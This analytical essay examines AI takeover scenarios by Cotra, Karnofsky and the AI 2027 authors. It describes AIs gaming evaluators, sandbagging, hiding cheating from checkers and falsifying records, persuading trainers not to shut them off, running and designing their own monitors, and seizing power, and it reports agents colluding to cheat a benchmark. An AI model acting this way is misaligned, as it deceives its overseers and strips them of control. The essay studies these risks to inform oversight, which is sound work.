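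Suppose evaluators misjudge 20 tasks in every 1,000, and each answer they like earns a point. An AI that is always honest earns 980 points and one that exploits their mistakes earns 1,000, so training favours the second. Magma can hire wiser evaluators, but Alex then does best by exploiting the mistakes that wise people make. Magma can also set traps, but Alex then does best by estimating how likely each opportunity to cheat is to be a trap. Honesty would score as well only if training contained no task in which Alex could see that dishonesty would score higher.

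Cotra does not think this would do much harm in the laboratory, since employees, advertisers and politicians distort the truth in similar ways all the time. She worries that Magma has not trained Alex to be honest and obedient, even though Alex's test results look the same as they would if Magma had. At this stage, Alex may care only about its score and have no plan to gain influence.

### Why a saleable product would look safe

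Companies have commercial reasons to fix many faults, because customers will not put up with a model that makes prejudiced remarks, encourages self-harm or deletes an entire codebase by mistake. Cotra expects ordinary behavioural training to remove most such faults, because people can recognise them and write tests for them. Even a company that was sincerely worried about safety could fix everything that its customers and critics complained of, and conclude that releasing Alex was responsible.

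Alex's behaviour would really improve, but Magma could learn little from this about the risk of a takeover. If safety research is going well, researchers find bad behaviour in weaker models, train it out, and find less of it as the models improve. They would see the same pattern if the models were learning to anticipate the tests, so a clean record would leave the odds unchanged, as in the earlier worked example. Cotra predicts that optimists and pessimists could cite the same results for years without persuading each other.

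Staging an opportunity for takeover might help, but Alex could wait for a sign that would be too hard to fake. Cotra borrows an example from Christiano, in which the AI waits until somebody factors an extremely large number. People will probably manage this one day, but it would take too many resources to do just for a training exercise.

Near the end of the essay, Cotra gives reasons why people might read ambiguous evidence optimistically. Models that play the training game would be extremely useful, and could help cure diseases and cut carbon emissions. Companies and countries that held back could fall far behind, and faster research would leave less time for each decision. She thinks people might need unmistakable evidence of danger before they refused to deploy such models, and might never get it. This is the closest she comes to arguing for the loosening step.

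### How control slips after release

Once Alex has passed its tests, Magma connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to the internet. Depending on their work, some copies may get money to invest, permission to hire people, or control of machinery. They design computer chips and robots and write software for training AI. Research speeds up at once because each copy reads and writes far faster than a person. It then speeds up further, as better chips and hardware bought with profits let Magma run more copies, and AI research makes each copy more efficient. Cotra thinks this could pack decades of innovation into months.

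Magma's staff keep scoring Alex's work as training continues, but they understand less of it. Cotra compares them to somebody from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge detailed decisions, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter, so they base their scores on whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off.

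The share of Alex's decisions that humans check can fall even if nobody cuts oversight. Suppose that Magma has 1,000 reviewers who each check 50 decisions a day, while a million copies of Alex each make 100 decisions a day. The reviewers see one decision in 2,000. If Magma then doubles its reviewers while the number of copies grows tenfold, they see one in 10,000, even though Magma is spending more on oversight than ever.

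People therefore lose control in two ways. Magma releases Alex because of its test results, which is the inference route. After the release, people lose the ability to follow the work without anyone deciding that they should, which is the dependence route. The race discourages Magma from slowing down at either point.

While people were firmly in charge, Alex did best by mostly giving them what they wanted. As its copies gain power relative to humanity, taking control eventually offers better prospects. If Alex cares about its score, it could seize the data centre and enter the maximum score itself. It could also take the people who enter the scores hostage, or show them fake records of a thriving company. If it cares about something else, it would still gain freedom and resources by escaping human control.

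Cotra allows that Alex might have come to care about helping people, but she would not count on it. Plain honesty scored worse than playing the training game, so even a benevolent Alex would have had to play it, and would have behaved in the laboratory just like an Alex with quite different aims. Cotra also considers the argument that AIs might have moral scruples, as most people do, but replies that people would not have to be psychopaths to rebel against a group with different values that had near-total control over them.

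In Cotra's account, the takeover happens because Alex successfully applies what it learned in training to new conditions. Larger models usually do this better, which reduces many everyday safety problems but would make this one worse.

### Why punishment may teach patience

Alex might try to seize power too early and fail. Under the naive safety assumption, Cotra expects Magma to treat this like any other bad behaviour by penalising the attempt heavily, searching the records for similar incidents and training Alex on imitations of them. Shutting Alex down permanently would be safer, but a competitor might then release something similar.

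A simple model shows what the penalty does to an AI that cares only about its score. Suppose that it gains g points by getting away with something and loses L points if people catch it, and that they catch it with probability p. The act is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p) × g > p × L, or equivalently p < g / (g + L)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the AI acts whenever the risk of being penalised is below 10%. If Magma raises the penalty to 99, the AI acts only when the risk is below 1%. Researchers would see far fewer incidents and might well feel reassured, though the AI would only have become more selective about when to act. No finite penalty lowers the threshold to zero, and a quick, successful coup carries little risk because it removes the people who would impose the penalty.

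In the LessWrong comments on *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, the AI researcher Carl Shulman argued that even an AI doing short tasks has reason to care about the distant future if developers lower its past scores when they later discover misconduct. The AI might also worry that if other AIs took over without its help, they would lower its past scores as a punishment.

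### Objections to Alex's motives

Several readers doubted that training would produce an AI like Alex. One asked why it should care about reward at all, since neuroscientists know that stimulating the brain can be intensely rewarding, yet they do not wire up their own brains. Cotra replied that she was predicting Alex's behaviour and was agnostic about what it would value. She said an AI with almost any motives might work out how to score well and do it.

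A commenter writing as Not Relevant thought that good habits might survive. Early in training, an AI could learn to be polite, avoid hurting people and warn them when a plan will go wrong. Because these habits score well, training would be unlikely to replace them once the AI understood its situation. Cotra answered that an AI could do slightly better at nearly every complex task by being less than fully candid, so training would keep rewarding it for doing so. The commenter found this fairly convincing, but still wondered whether the pursuit of reward would replace the AI's other motives or become one motive among several.

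Peter McCluskey suspected that a company in a hurry would train Alex on quick results, producing an AI that cared little about the distant future. Cotra thought it natural for developers to give a provisional score straight away and correct it as they learned more, which would reward long-range planning without slowing training down. Ivan Vendrov pointed out that training changes a model in small steps, so its abilities should grow gradually. Even with gradual growth, developers might not get a chance to catch clumsy deception early. Another commenter, dsj, described an AI that repeatedly considers deceiving people, correctly judges that it would fail, and starts only once it is good enough to succeed.

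A reader called Shiroe complained that Cotra could name hardly any realistic experiment that would change her mind. Cotra agreed that this was difficult with the models of 2022, which in her view lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. She said that a long run of correct predictions about exactly how training fails to maximise reward would reassure her. One such prediction might be that a model rewarded for approaching red objects will go to purple ones instead. She also said that she did not think the situation was hopeless and put the probability of doom from AI at about 25%.

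Cotra thinks takeover is more likely than not if all three of her assumptions hold. If doom and takeover mean roughly the same thing here, her overall figure of 25% implies that she thought it less than 50% likely that all three would hold, so the story of Alex is not her forecast.

Models have since come much closer to playing the training game. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which were impossible because of a design error. Cotra, by then a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, helped investigate what followed and described it on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and within four hours they had a cheat that would have worked on every task. They then spent five days looking for ways to hide their cheating from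 a checker that they expected to read their records, although OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include one. Some falsified their records, and agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

As Cotra had described, these agents worked to satisfy a scorer while knowingly ignoring what the task's designers wanted. But they were much less careful than Alex, because they wrote down their reasoning where investigators could read it. Cheating on a test is also very different from seeking lasting power, so the incident supports her account of the training game more than her account of the takeover.

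### Karnofsky's sequel: the incident chart

Cotra wrote that her colleague Holden Karnofsky would relax her assumptions in later posts. His *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) relaxes them only in part. He replaces Magma with many companies and the single release with years of gradual adoption, and he shows people arguing over the warning signs Cotra had set aside. But he calls the story his default picture of what happens if people pay little attention to the risks, so a version of the naive safety assumption remains. He describes the piece as "more about visualizing possibilities than about providing arguments".

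The story begins with AI systems in customer service that give false information about products, explain how to do dangerous things, or insult customers. Some also refuse to answer reasonable questions because their makers have penalised mistakes too heavily. Companies train these faults away. Some observers celebrate because it seems that market pressure will ensure safety, since companies have to make their products safe to sell them.

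A few years later, AI systems are about as useful to a research team as a top human scientist. They write papers on AI and design chips. They also help with safety research, but that field is small and progresses more slowly. Companies start giving AIs open-ended instructions, such as designing a car that outsells all the others. More serious incidents follow. Some AIs fake data to make their new algorithms look better, and others, told to make money, break into bank accounts. A few form relationships with their trainers and persuade them to give good scores, or even to refuse to shut the AIs off. Developers respond as they did before, and the incidents again become rarer. In Karnofsky's telling, the AIs have learned to avoid thefts that people would eventually discover and to look for ones they can get away with permanently.

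Karnofsky then imagines a debate between two people, A and B, at a leading AI company. B fears that a model ten times larger could lead to disaster. A says the safety training has been incredibly successful and shows B a chart in which concerning incidents have plummeted as the AIs have become more powerful. A argues that if the trend continues, a big enough model should essentially never have an incident. B replies that smarter AIs may just be better at not getting caught. B adds that the company's own experts spent a week examining an AI that had stolen money and still could not explain why it had done so.

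By relying on the chart, A repeats the public's mistake about smarter cars in Bostrom's story. But when B presses the point, A argues from competition instead. A says that if the company pauses, a less cautious one will go ahead, and if the government regulates everyone, other countries will catch up. Even improving security and increasing the safety budget would take too much time, according to A. Karnofsky had already described this dilemma in *Racing through a minefield* (2022), where moving too fast could cause a catastrophe and moving too slowly could let somebody less careful cause one.

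A illustrates both the inference and competition routes. It is hard to tell whether A believes the chart or finds it convenient, and the company would do the same thing either way. This makes the remedy less obvious, because A would still have an argument for going ahead if B disproved the chart.

Versions of this debate take place in many companies, and AIs spread into corporate finance, lawmaking and military planning. Other AIs build and train many of them. Eventually interpretability tools improve, and researchers often find signs that an AI is seeking as much power as it can get without detection. Critics call the readings unreliable, or point out that humans like power too. At one bank, AIs disable the security system so that other AIs can rob it. A new party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country, and many suspect that AIs have bribed or manipulated its members. Many people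 call for an immediate halt, but by the time anyone has diagnosed an incident, developers have replaced the AI behind it with a better one, and AIs end up with essentially all the power.

Karnofsky includes these dramatic warnings to show that even they might not be enough, and says real events could move too fast to provide so many. In an interview later in 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he said that much of the case for telling such stories depends on the theory that things could move far faster than anyone expects. His plot also depends heavily on this theory, because if AI improved slowly, people would have time to diagnose the bank robbery and act on what they learned.

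### The King Lear problem

In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Karnofsky gives four reasons why an AI that looks safe may not be, and he uses Shakespeare's *King Lear* to explain one of them. Lear gives up his throne and divides his kingdom between two daughters who have flattered him, and they show their contempt once they have power and he has none. Similarly, people can learn how an AI behaves while they can still modify it or switch it off, but they cannot run a clean test of how it would behave if it controlled them.

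He distinguishes this from what he calls the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping programme. Armstrong was already breaking the rules, so a good enough investigation could find evidence, and eventually one did. An AI with the King Lear problem may really be behaving well for now. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky says that thorough auditing in many real settings could usefully make AIs honest wherever they expect to get caught, but would leave the King Lear problem unsolved. In the threshold model above, auditing raises p only while auditors have the power to punish.

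The King Lear problem includes Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it could arise even with an AI that has no plan to turn on anyone. Christiano's warning about rewarding systems that seem nice also applies to Lear's decision to banish the one daughter who refuses to flatter him.

Karnofsky's other two problems concern AI that is still developing. Studying early, weaker systems may be like studying human medicine only in mice, because those systems may be unable to do the things that worry researchers. And even if AI of roughly human ability proved safe, AI far beyond it would be as hard to prepare for as a first meeting with extraterrestrials. By 2026 the comparison with mice was somewhat less apt, because models could already deceive people in ways that researchers could study.

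### Why people might stop checking

Karnofsky makes the best argument for the loosening step in his replies to a sceptical reader in the LessWrong comments on *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. The reader thought developers could prevent most of the incidents by building in firm limits. One program could predict share prices, another could choose trades and a third could place the orders, and none would need the ability to hack a bank. A general AI could propose plans without being able to carry them out, so a person could reject any plan they disliked.

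Karnofsky saw some hope in this but thought it would be slower and more complicated than giving an AI a goal and leaving it to work. While AI is unreliable, the extra effort is worthwhile because unchecked work is often useless. As AI improves, the commercial reason for checking disappears, and he expected a "constant temptation to skimp on independent checks". Each time people remove a safeguard, the work gets done faster and they see nothing go wrong, because any harm that remains is hidden from them.

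This argument also applies outside the story, and it doesn't depend on anyone being foolish. Judging by what they can see, a manager acts sensibly in dropping a check that takes effort and has found nothing for a year. Good performance can therefore weaken oversight even if nobody asks whether the AI is aligned. However, Karnofsky gives no figures for how strong the temptation to reduce oversight is, and he does not show that companies would give in to it when the stakes are high.

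The reader partly agreed, saying that people might well sleep in a self-driving car with a long safety record, but that the car's route would be fairly predictable. The reader thought people were much less likely to let a largely untested system pursue new goals unmonitored, especially if they could be legally liable for what it did. The story depends on people extending their trust from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones. Karnofsky's argument is weaker for unfamiliar tasks, because they have no record of success to make checking look wasteful. It is stronger if the same general system does both kinds of task and people give it slightly harder work each month.

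The reader also challenged Karnofsky to name a task in which harm would go unnoticed for months or years. He gave the examples of programmers who cut corners and leave faults for others to find, and officials who seem loyal while plotting a coup. The reader objected that overlooking a software fault is very different from overlooking a plot, because plotting takes foresight, and developers who gave an AI that ability would surely add safeguards. Karnofsky expected AIs to gain such abilities as they took on more ambitious work. He found the proposed safeguards reasonable but expensive, and thought companies might skip them if competition was intense and the AIs were hiding the evidence of risk.

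Another objection was that the story combines too many failures, since people ignore the danger even after it is widely known. Karnofsky replied that in his scenario few people are aware of the danger until late, and that good regulation often takes longer to design than the whole scenario might last. His reply defends the story as a possibility, but it also confirms that he assumes the low level of attention.

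One remedy Karnofsky suggests is for a careful company with a clear lead to use that lead for safety research. Another commenter feared that every company would see itself as that company and use this to justify carrying on, without knowing when it was supposed to pause. Karnofsky shared this concern. He thought that people who constantly considered the risks should in theory be able to choose a reasonable time to pause, but that making a pause likely in practice would take a lot of work beforehand.

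In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Cotra described the pressure to stop checking AIs' work as a problem for real companies. She noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to use AI more and more in their own safety work as it improved. Checking all of that work would slow everything down, but leaving it unchecked may give the AIs the power to take over. She wants developers to combine alignment and interpretability research with control techniques, which aim to keep even an untrustworthy AI from doing harm, until they can feel comfortable relying on its output. In 2022 she had assumed a company whose precautions were too weak. In the interview she explained why a company that understood the danger might still be tempted to stop checking too soon.

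## AI 2027: from in-house researcher to adviser of governments

Several months before that interview, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a story centred on the same temptation. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. His four co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story goes month by month and gives figures for almost everything, from the number of AI copies at work to the company's approval rating.

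A fictional American company called OpenBrain leads AI development, and its main foreign rival is a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next, from Agent-1 to Agent-5. In October 2027 a committee votes on whether to keep using a model that may be working against the company. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using it and AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while in the "slowdown" ending OpenBrain stops using it and people keep control.

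OpenBrain trains its models to follow the Spec, a written statement of goals and rules. Its staff can see whether a model behaves as the Spec requires, but they cannot look inside the model to find out why.

### Small purchases and a secret model

AI 2027 describes the first loosening of human oversight in a footnote. In mid-2025, AI assistants can order a takeaway but ask the user to confirm each purchase, and most people are reluctant to let them buy anything unsupervised. Over the next few years, the assistants become more reliable, people start to trust them, and it becomes normal to let them make small purchases automatically.

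AI 2027 asserts this without support, but it hardly needs any. A wrong burrito order costs a few dollars and the user finds out within the hour, so it is sensible to trust the assistant after a series of correct orders. The later steps are different because mistakes do more harm and may take years to show.

Outsiders then lose sight of the technology, for reasons that have little to do with trust. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection if it wanted to. The company decides not to release the model, which looks responsible but also suits the company, because it would rather use Agent-2 for its own research. About 250 people in the company and the government know what the model can do, and only ten of them work on alignment. In May the government demands security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines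 or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing that they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute doesn't get to see Agent-2, because its agreement to see models before deployment covers only public releases.

An AI can gain autonomy without anyone believing it is safe. In *AI 2027*, the company says it keeps the model secret because the model is dangerous. This secrecy excludes many of the people who might have questioned later decisions, so limits on the AI are loosened partly because people are alarmed by it.

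### Sceptics have to prove their case

By spring OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times normal speed. The company plans to align Agent-3, check that it is aligned, and then use it to align its successor. Kokotajlo and colleagues borrowed this plan from one Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever published at OpenAI in 2023.

Alignment partly works, but the check on Agent-3 is inconclusive because its behaviour fits several explanations. It may have adopted the Spec, it may behave differently when circumstances change, or it may be plotting and biding its time. Most insiders accept the first explanation because they have no specific evidence for the others, and work on the successor begins. The company believes its techniques "seem to work well enough in practice", so anyone who doubts them has to show why.

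The same test results can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has to prove what. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% chance that Agent-3 is aligned. If sceptics had to show that it is probably misaligned, they would fail, because the chance of that is only 20%. The company would also fail if it had to show a 99% chance of alignment.

OpenBrain's own experiments should also strengthen the sceptics' case. Its safety team builds misaligned models to see whether the usual techniques would correct them. The worst of these models pretend to be aligned in training and tests, then behave very differently in use. A misaligned model could therefore pass OpenBrain's tests, though this doesn't show that Agent-3 has done so. OpenBrain catches Agent-3 lying less often as training goes on, which could mean that Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. Karnofsky's incident chart was ambiguous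 in the same way.

According to *AI 2027*, the insiders are partly right. Agent-3 is not scheming, but it tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain instead of what is good, and it is reliably honest only about things that training can check. It also tells people what they want to hear. When staff ask about the AI race, it replies that there are serious theoretical concerns but that current methods seem to be working. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a note that the company's internal culture favours optimism and condemns "doomerism", and that training has implicitly taught Agent-3 to agree. Its answer therefore does not give staff an independent second opinion.

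AI 2027 explains at length why an AI's goals are hard to check, and the difficulty is real. It gives much less support for its account of how the company responds. Many readers will recognise the attitude that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, but they give no evidence that a real company would hold it when the stakes were this high.

### Good advice on quick decisions

In June, OpenBrain's managers start asking Agent-3 for strategic advice, such as how to divide resources and how to handle the government. They are wary of deferring to it at first, but this fades as it proves useful and builds a strong record on short-term decisions.

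A record gathered over three months can include only decisions whose results arrive within three months. Managers soon learn whether Agent-3 was right to suggest moving computers from one project to another, but they may not find out for years whether it gave good advice about how much to tell the White House. *AI 2027* acknowledges that Agent-3's habit of flattery makes it less helpful where results are hard to judge. But a manager who has seen it be right about computers for three months may well listen to its advice about the White House. This is a clear case of the inference route, though Kokotajlo and colleagues assert it in a couple of sentences.

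Other people in the story are much less trusting. In July OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, and 25% of Americans approve of the company while 60% disapprove. In August the President worries that the AIs may be flattering him to betray him later, as people have done throughout his career. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient. Officials start planning for a rogue AI and agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. The plot doesn't depend on public trust, because the public has little say over how OpenBrain uses its models.

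### Agent-4 becomes the guard

By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human speed and making a year of research progress every week. Agent-4 is scheming, but it doesn't try to escape, because as long as it looks aligned, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of Agent-5.

One of those responsibilities is the company's cybersecurity. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a natural choice, since Agent-4 is better at hacking than any person and Chinese infiltration is a severe risk. Chinese spies had stolen Agent-2 in February, and OpenBrain noticed because a copy of Agent-1 that was monitoring the network spotted an unusual transfer. Agent-4 now monitors the network, so OpenBrain would have to rely on Agent-4 to report any unauthorized transfer that Agent-4 itself made.

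OpenBrain chooses Agent-4 mainly because it is the best defender available against a dangerous opponent. Its good behaviour plays only a small part, though a bad record might have ruled it out. The same reasoning applies outside the story, since any company that expected attacks from a foreign state would be reluctant to use its second-best defence. This makes the step, which combines competition with dependence, one of the better-argued ones.

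Copies of Agent-3 still read every line of code that Agent-4 writes, but Agent-4 is much cleverer than they are. Limited computing power also restricts the checking. In one footnote's example, a company spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring, using a model that needs a tenth as much to run as Agent-4. If Agent-4 uses nearly all the rest, the monitor can check about one in ten of its computational steps. Checking all of them would take roughly 10% of the company's computing power, which is a lot to give up during a race.

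### The memo and the vote

Agent-3 then finds that Agent-4 does some alignment research better when researchers add random noise to the model, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do that research badly. Probes also suggest that Agent-4's internal activity often concerns deception and takeover, sometimes when its task has nothing to do with them. Each finding could be a fluke, and the probes are known to give false alarms. But together the findings worry the alignment researchers enough that they circulate a memo arguing that Agent-4 may be working against the company.

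The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits and demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and officials.

The worried researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that the whole project depends on it, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive feigns neutrality and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better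 monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Early good behaviour only partly explains this vote. All ten members have heard the case against Agent-4, and four of them want to stop. The other six can vote to continue without believing it is safe, as long as they think the evidence is too weak to justify letting China catch up. Agent-4's record supports their position by making the warning signs look like oddities in a system that otherwise works, but waiting for better evidence seems too risky because the rival is two months behind.

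Inconclusive evidence can still point to an enormous risk. If the committee starts out 90% confident that Agent-4 is not scheming, and 80% of schemers but only 20% of other AIs would show signs like these, then the chance that Agent-4 is scheming is about 31%. Out of 1,000 such AIs, 80 of the 100 schemers and 180 of the 900 others would show the signs, so 80 of the 260 that show them would be schemers. A committee member could truthfully say that Agent-4 is probably innocent while accepting nearly a one-in-three chance that an enemy is running the company's research.

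The argument from competition also has a gap, because the committee never considers how much safety it could gain by giving up part of OpenBrain's lead. If DeepCent is two months behind, OpenBrain could pause for three weeks and still be more than a month ahead, as long as DeepCent didn't speed up. The safety team asks for an open-ended pause, the chief executive offers almost none, and nobody proposes something in between. Three weeks might not have been enough to settle the matter, and in the slowdown ending OpenBrain does lose its lead.

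OpenBrain's larger lead doesn't make its leaders or the President more cautious. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader, frightened by evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. The American public mostly supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees to continue. A month earlier, the reason not to pause was that DeepCent was too close behind. If people reason like this, measures that hold DeepCent back, such as tighter controls on chip exports, won't necessarily lead to more time for safety.

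Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the committee's vote and wrote the slowdown ending, in which it goes 6–4 the other way. Two members changing sides would be enough to switch the ending. The writers therefore chose the result of the vote, although a real committee might well hear the same arguments.

After the vote, OpenBrain makes some quick changes to the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little. The warning signs disappear, and OpenBrain's leaders are too easily convinced that they have reduced the risk. The changes hide the fault without fixing it, as a patch does in Christiano's 2021 story.

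Kokotajlo and colleagues also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. They were unsure how much effort and expertise the leading company would devote to looking. Without the memo there would have been no vote, and the plot would have had to rely much more on Agent-4's good behaviour.

### Nothing bad has happened since

Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain deploys it internally after some debate. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people. It can predict which evidence would make the committee stop or trust it more, and it controls which of that evidence the committee sees.

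The committee is easy to persuade. Its members "already decided things were probably fine months ago", nothing bad has happened since, and China is still close behind. But by the scenario's own calendar the vote was less than two months earlier, so the record is short. It is also poor because the AI under suspicion chose the results, unlike in the earlier arithmetic, where the testers at least chose the tests. The committee still gives Agent-5 more autonomy in running power plants and data centres, developing products, lobbying and defence research.

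The committee keeps the monitoring system, but Agent-5 designed much of it. Agent-5 is also cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4. Managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent monitor, so they leave most of the checking to the obsolete Agent-2. Karnofsky expected a constant temptation to skimp on checks, and here it comes from a routine comparison of running costs.

By December a few people are warning that Agent-5 is gathering power. Others dismiss them because earlier warnings about biological weapons, disinformation and stock market crashes didn't come true. The public in Bostrom's scenario dismisses alarmists for the same reason. But at least one of the failed predictions is weak evidence against the people who made it. In July an outside evaluator found that Agent-3-mini, after some retraining, could give amateurs frighteningly good help with biological weapons.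 Terrorists could make little use of it because OpenBrain kept it on its own servers and it resisted misuse. When precautions prevent a disaster, people may remember the warning as a false alarm. The earlier warnings were also mostly about what people might do with AI, so they reveal little about Agent-5's goals.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 becomes an adviser to members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day, and losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Some refuse to use it, and rivals who do use it outperform them. This is a good reason to think AI could gain power through people's dependence on it, since officials who distrust Agent-5 still have to compete with those who don't, and over time the people in office will tend to be the ones who rely on it. According to AI 2027, the plot would make sense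 even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public and justifies the release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. The safety case shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors, and a footnote confirms that this is true. But it covers only misuse, and an AI that would never help a terrorist could still be planning to take power itself.

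Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and the commanders overcome their discomfort about taking people out of military decisions. China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. For their own purposes, the AIs now encourage the rivalry that put pressure on the committee in October 2027.

In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the interests of the AIs that designed it. By then everyone knows that humans would lose a fight with the AIs, but each week without treachery makes people more confident that no fight is coming.

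By 2029 Consensus-1 could win a conflict with people, but a week without an attack is only weak evidence that it is aligned. It grows stronger the longer it waits, so even if it is misaligned it has no reason to strike until it is ready. A quiet week might be better evidence than a passed test in 2027 if a misaligned AI that could win might strike at any time. If it had a 1% chance of striking in any given week, a quiet year would raise people's confidence that it was aligned from 80% to about 87%. Trust also matters much less by then, because people have little authority left to hand over. In early 2030 Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into the areas where people live, and a few months later it kills them.

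### The argument about safety cases

By 2028 people treat the AI safety community as a joke. A footnote sketches how a remaining critic might argue with a defender of the AIs. The defender says that the safety cases are pretty convincing and that nothing bad has happened so far. The critic objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, which are not deductive proofs and rest on some assumptions that seem subtly flawed. The defender answers that of course they aren't proofs, that the assumptions seem fine, and that the critic is grasping at straws.

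The defender offers the documents and the clean record as two reasons for trust. If the documents cite the record as evidence, the defender is partly counting the record twice.

The critic's point about who wrote the safety cases greatly reduces their value as evidence, though they could still be right. If human engineers can write a convincing case for 90% of safe systems and only 10% of unsafe ones, then out of 800 safe AIs and 200 unsafe ones, 720 safe AIs and 20 unsafe ones would have convincing cases. Reading such a case should raise a person's confidence that an AI is safe from 80% to about 97%. But a superintelligence might write a convincing case for 99% of systems, whether or not they are safe, and then reading one should leave that confidence at 80%.

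The complaint about proof is weaker. Engineers do not deduce a bridge's safety from axioms, and no AI could satisfy a critic who demanded such a proof. Danaher made a similar complaint about Bostrom.

The critic's best point is about flawed assumptions, because people could investigate it. If a safety case depends on a tool for reading an AI's thoughts, people can ask who made the tool and test it on examples the AI did not prepare. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 made such a tool, and the tool's reassuring readings are false. The defender replies only that the assumptions seem fine, but they would also seem fine if a much smarter author had chosen them to mislead.

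Even a 5% chance of a real flaw would justify a thorough investigation when everyone's life is at stake. The defender's impatience still has some merit, since nobody can look into every suspicion, and the critics' many failed predictions of disaster are a reason to think this critic is probably wrong too.

However, a thorough investigation may no longer be possible, because people can read Agent-5's code but cannot understand it. If nobody can tell whether the assumptions are true, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, which OpenBrain decided in April 2027. At that time people could still check some of the AI's work, and a stricter rule might have delayed the company by a few months.

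### Routes and support

| Step in the race branch | Main route | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants make small purchases unsupervised (from 2025) | Inference | Asserted |
| Sceptics carry the burden of proof (April 2027) | Inference | Asserted |
| Managers defer to Agent-3 (June 2027) | Inference | Asserted |
| Agent-4 runs cybersecurity (September 2027) | Competition and dependence | Argued |
| Committee votes to keep using Agent-4 (October 2027) | Competition | Stipulated, with arguments on both sides |
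| Agent-5 gains wider autonomy (November 2027) | Inference and competition | Argued, if the AI controls the evidence |
| Officials come to rely on Agent-5 (December 2027) | Dependence | Argued briefly |
| Military takes people out of decisions (2028) | Competition | Asserted |
| Quiet weeks add to trust (2029) | Inference | Asserted |

Inference appears in the most steps, but the committee's decision not to shut down Agent-4 determines the ending, and trust plays a secondary part in that decision. If the committee had shut down Agent-4, Agent-4 could not have designed Agent-5, and the later steps would not have followed.

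### What a tabletop exercise can show

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded it and started again. They say much of the scenario is guesswork, and that the forecast is considerably better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. All the steps from April 2027 onwards fall in the less certain period.

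AI 2027 also has five supplements. According to a listing by SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, they forecast computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress after full automation of coding, AI goals and security. None is about human decision-making. Readers can examine a model of how much Agent-3 would speed up research, but there is no comparable model of why six out of ten people would vote to keep using Agent-4. That part of the scenario is supported mainly by the exercises.

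In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a simulation run by a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. About a dozen people took part, each with a role such as the US President, the President's chief of staff or the whole AI safety community. Each thirty-minute round represented a few months, and AI advanced at the pace of the published scenario. Adler rolled dice to find out what his character valued. It would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil.

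A game like this can reveal moves that a lone writer would miss and show whether people who know the field find a decision believable when they have to make it themselves. It is less useful for estimating how often something would happen, because the players do not choose how fast AI improves and do not face the real consequences of losing the race with China.

A thirty-minute round also cannot reproduce the months of trouble-free work through which people come to rely on an AI. The players know they are in a simulation of an AI crisis, so they are probably more suspicious than office workers using a helpful tool. Rivalry is much easier to stage, since it takes only two players who want to beat each other. The exercises are therefore probably better evidence for the competitive steps than for the steps in which people gradually trust the AI more, and they may underestimate how readily people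 would do so.

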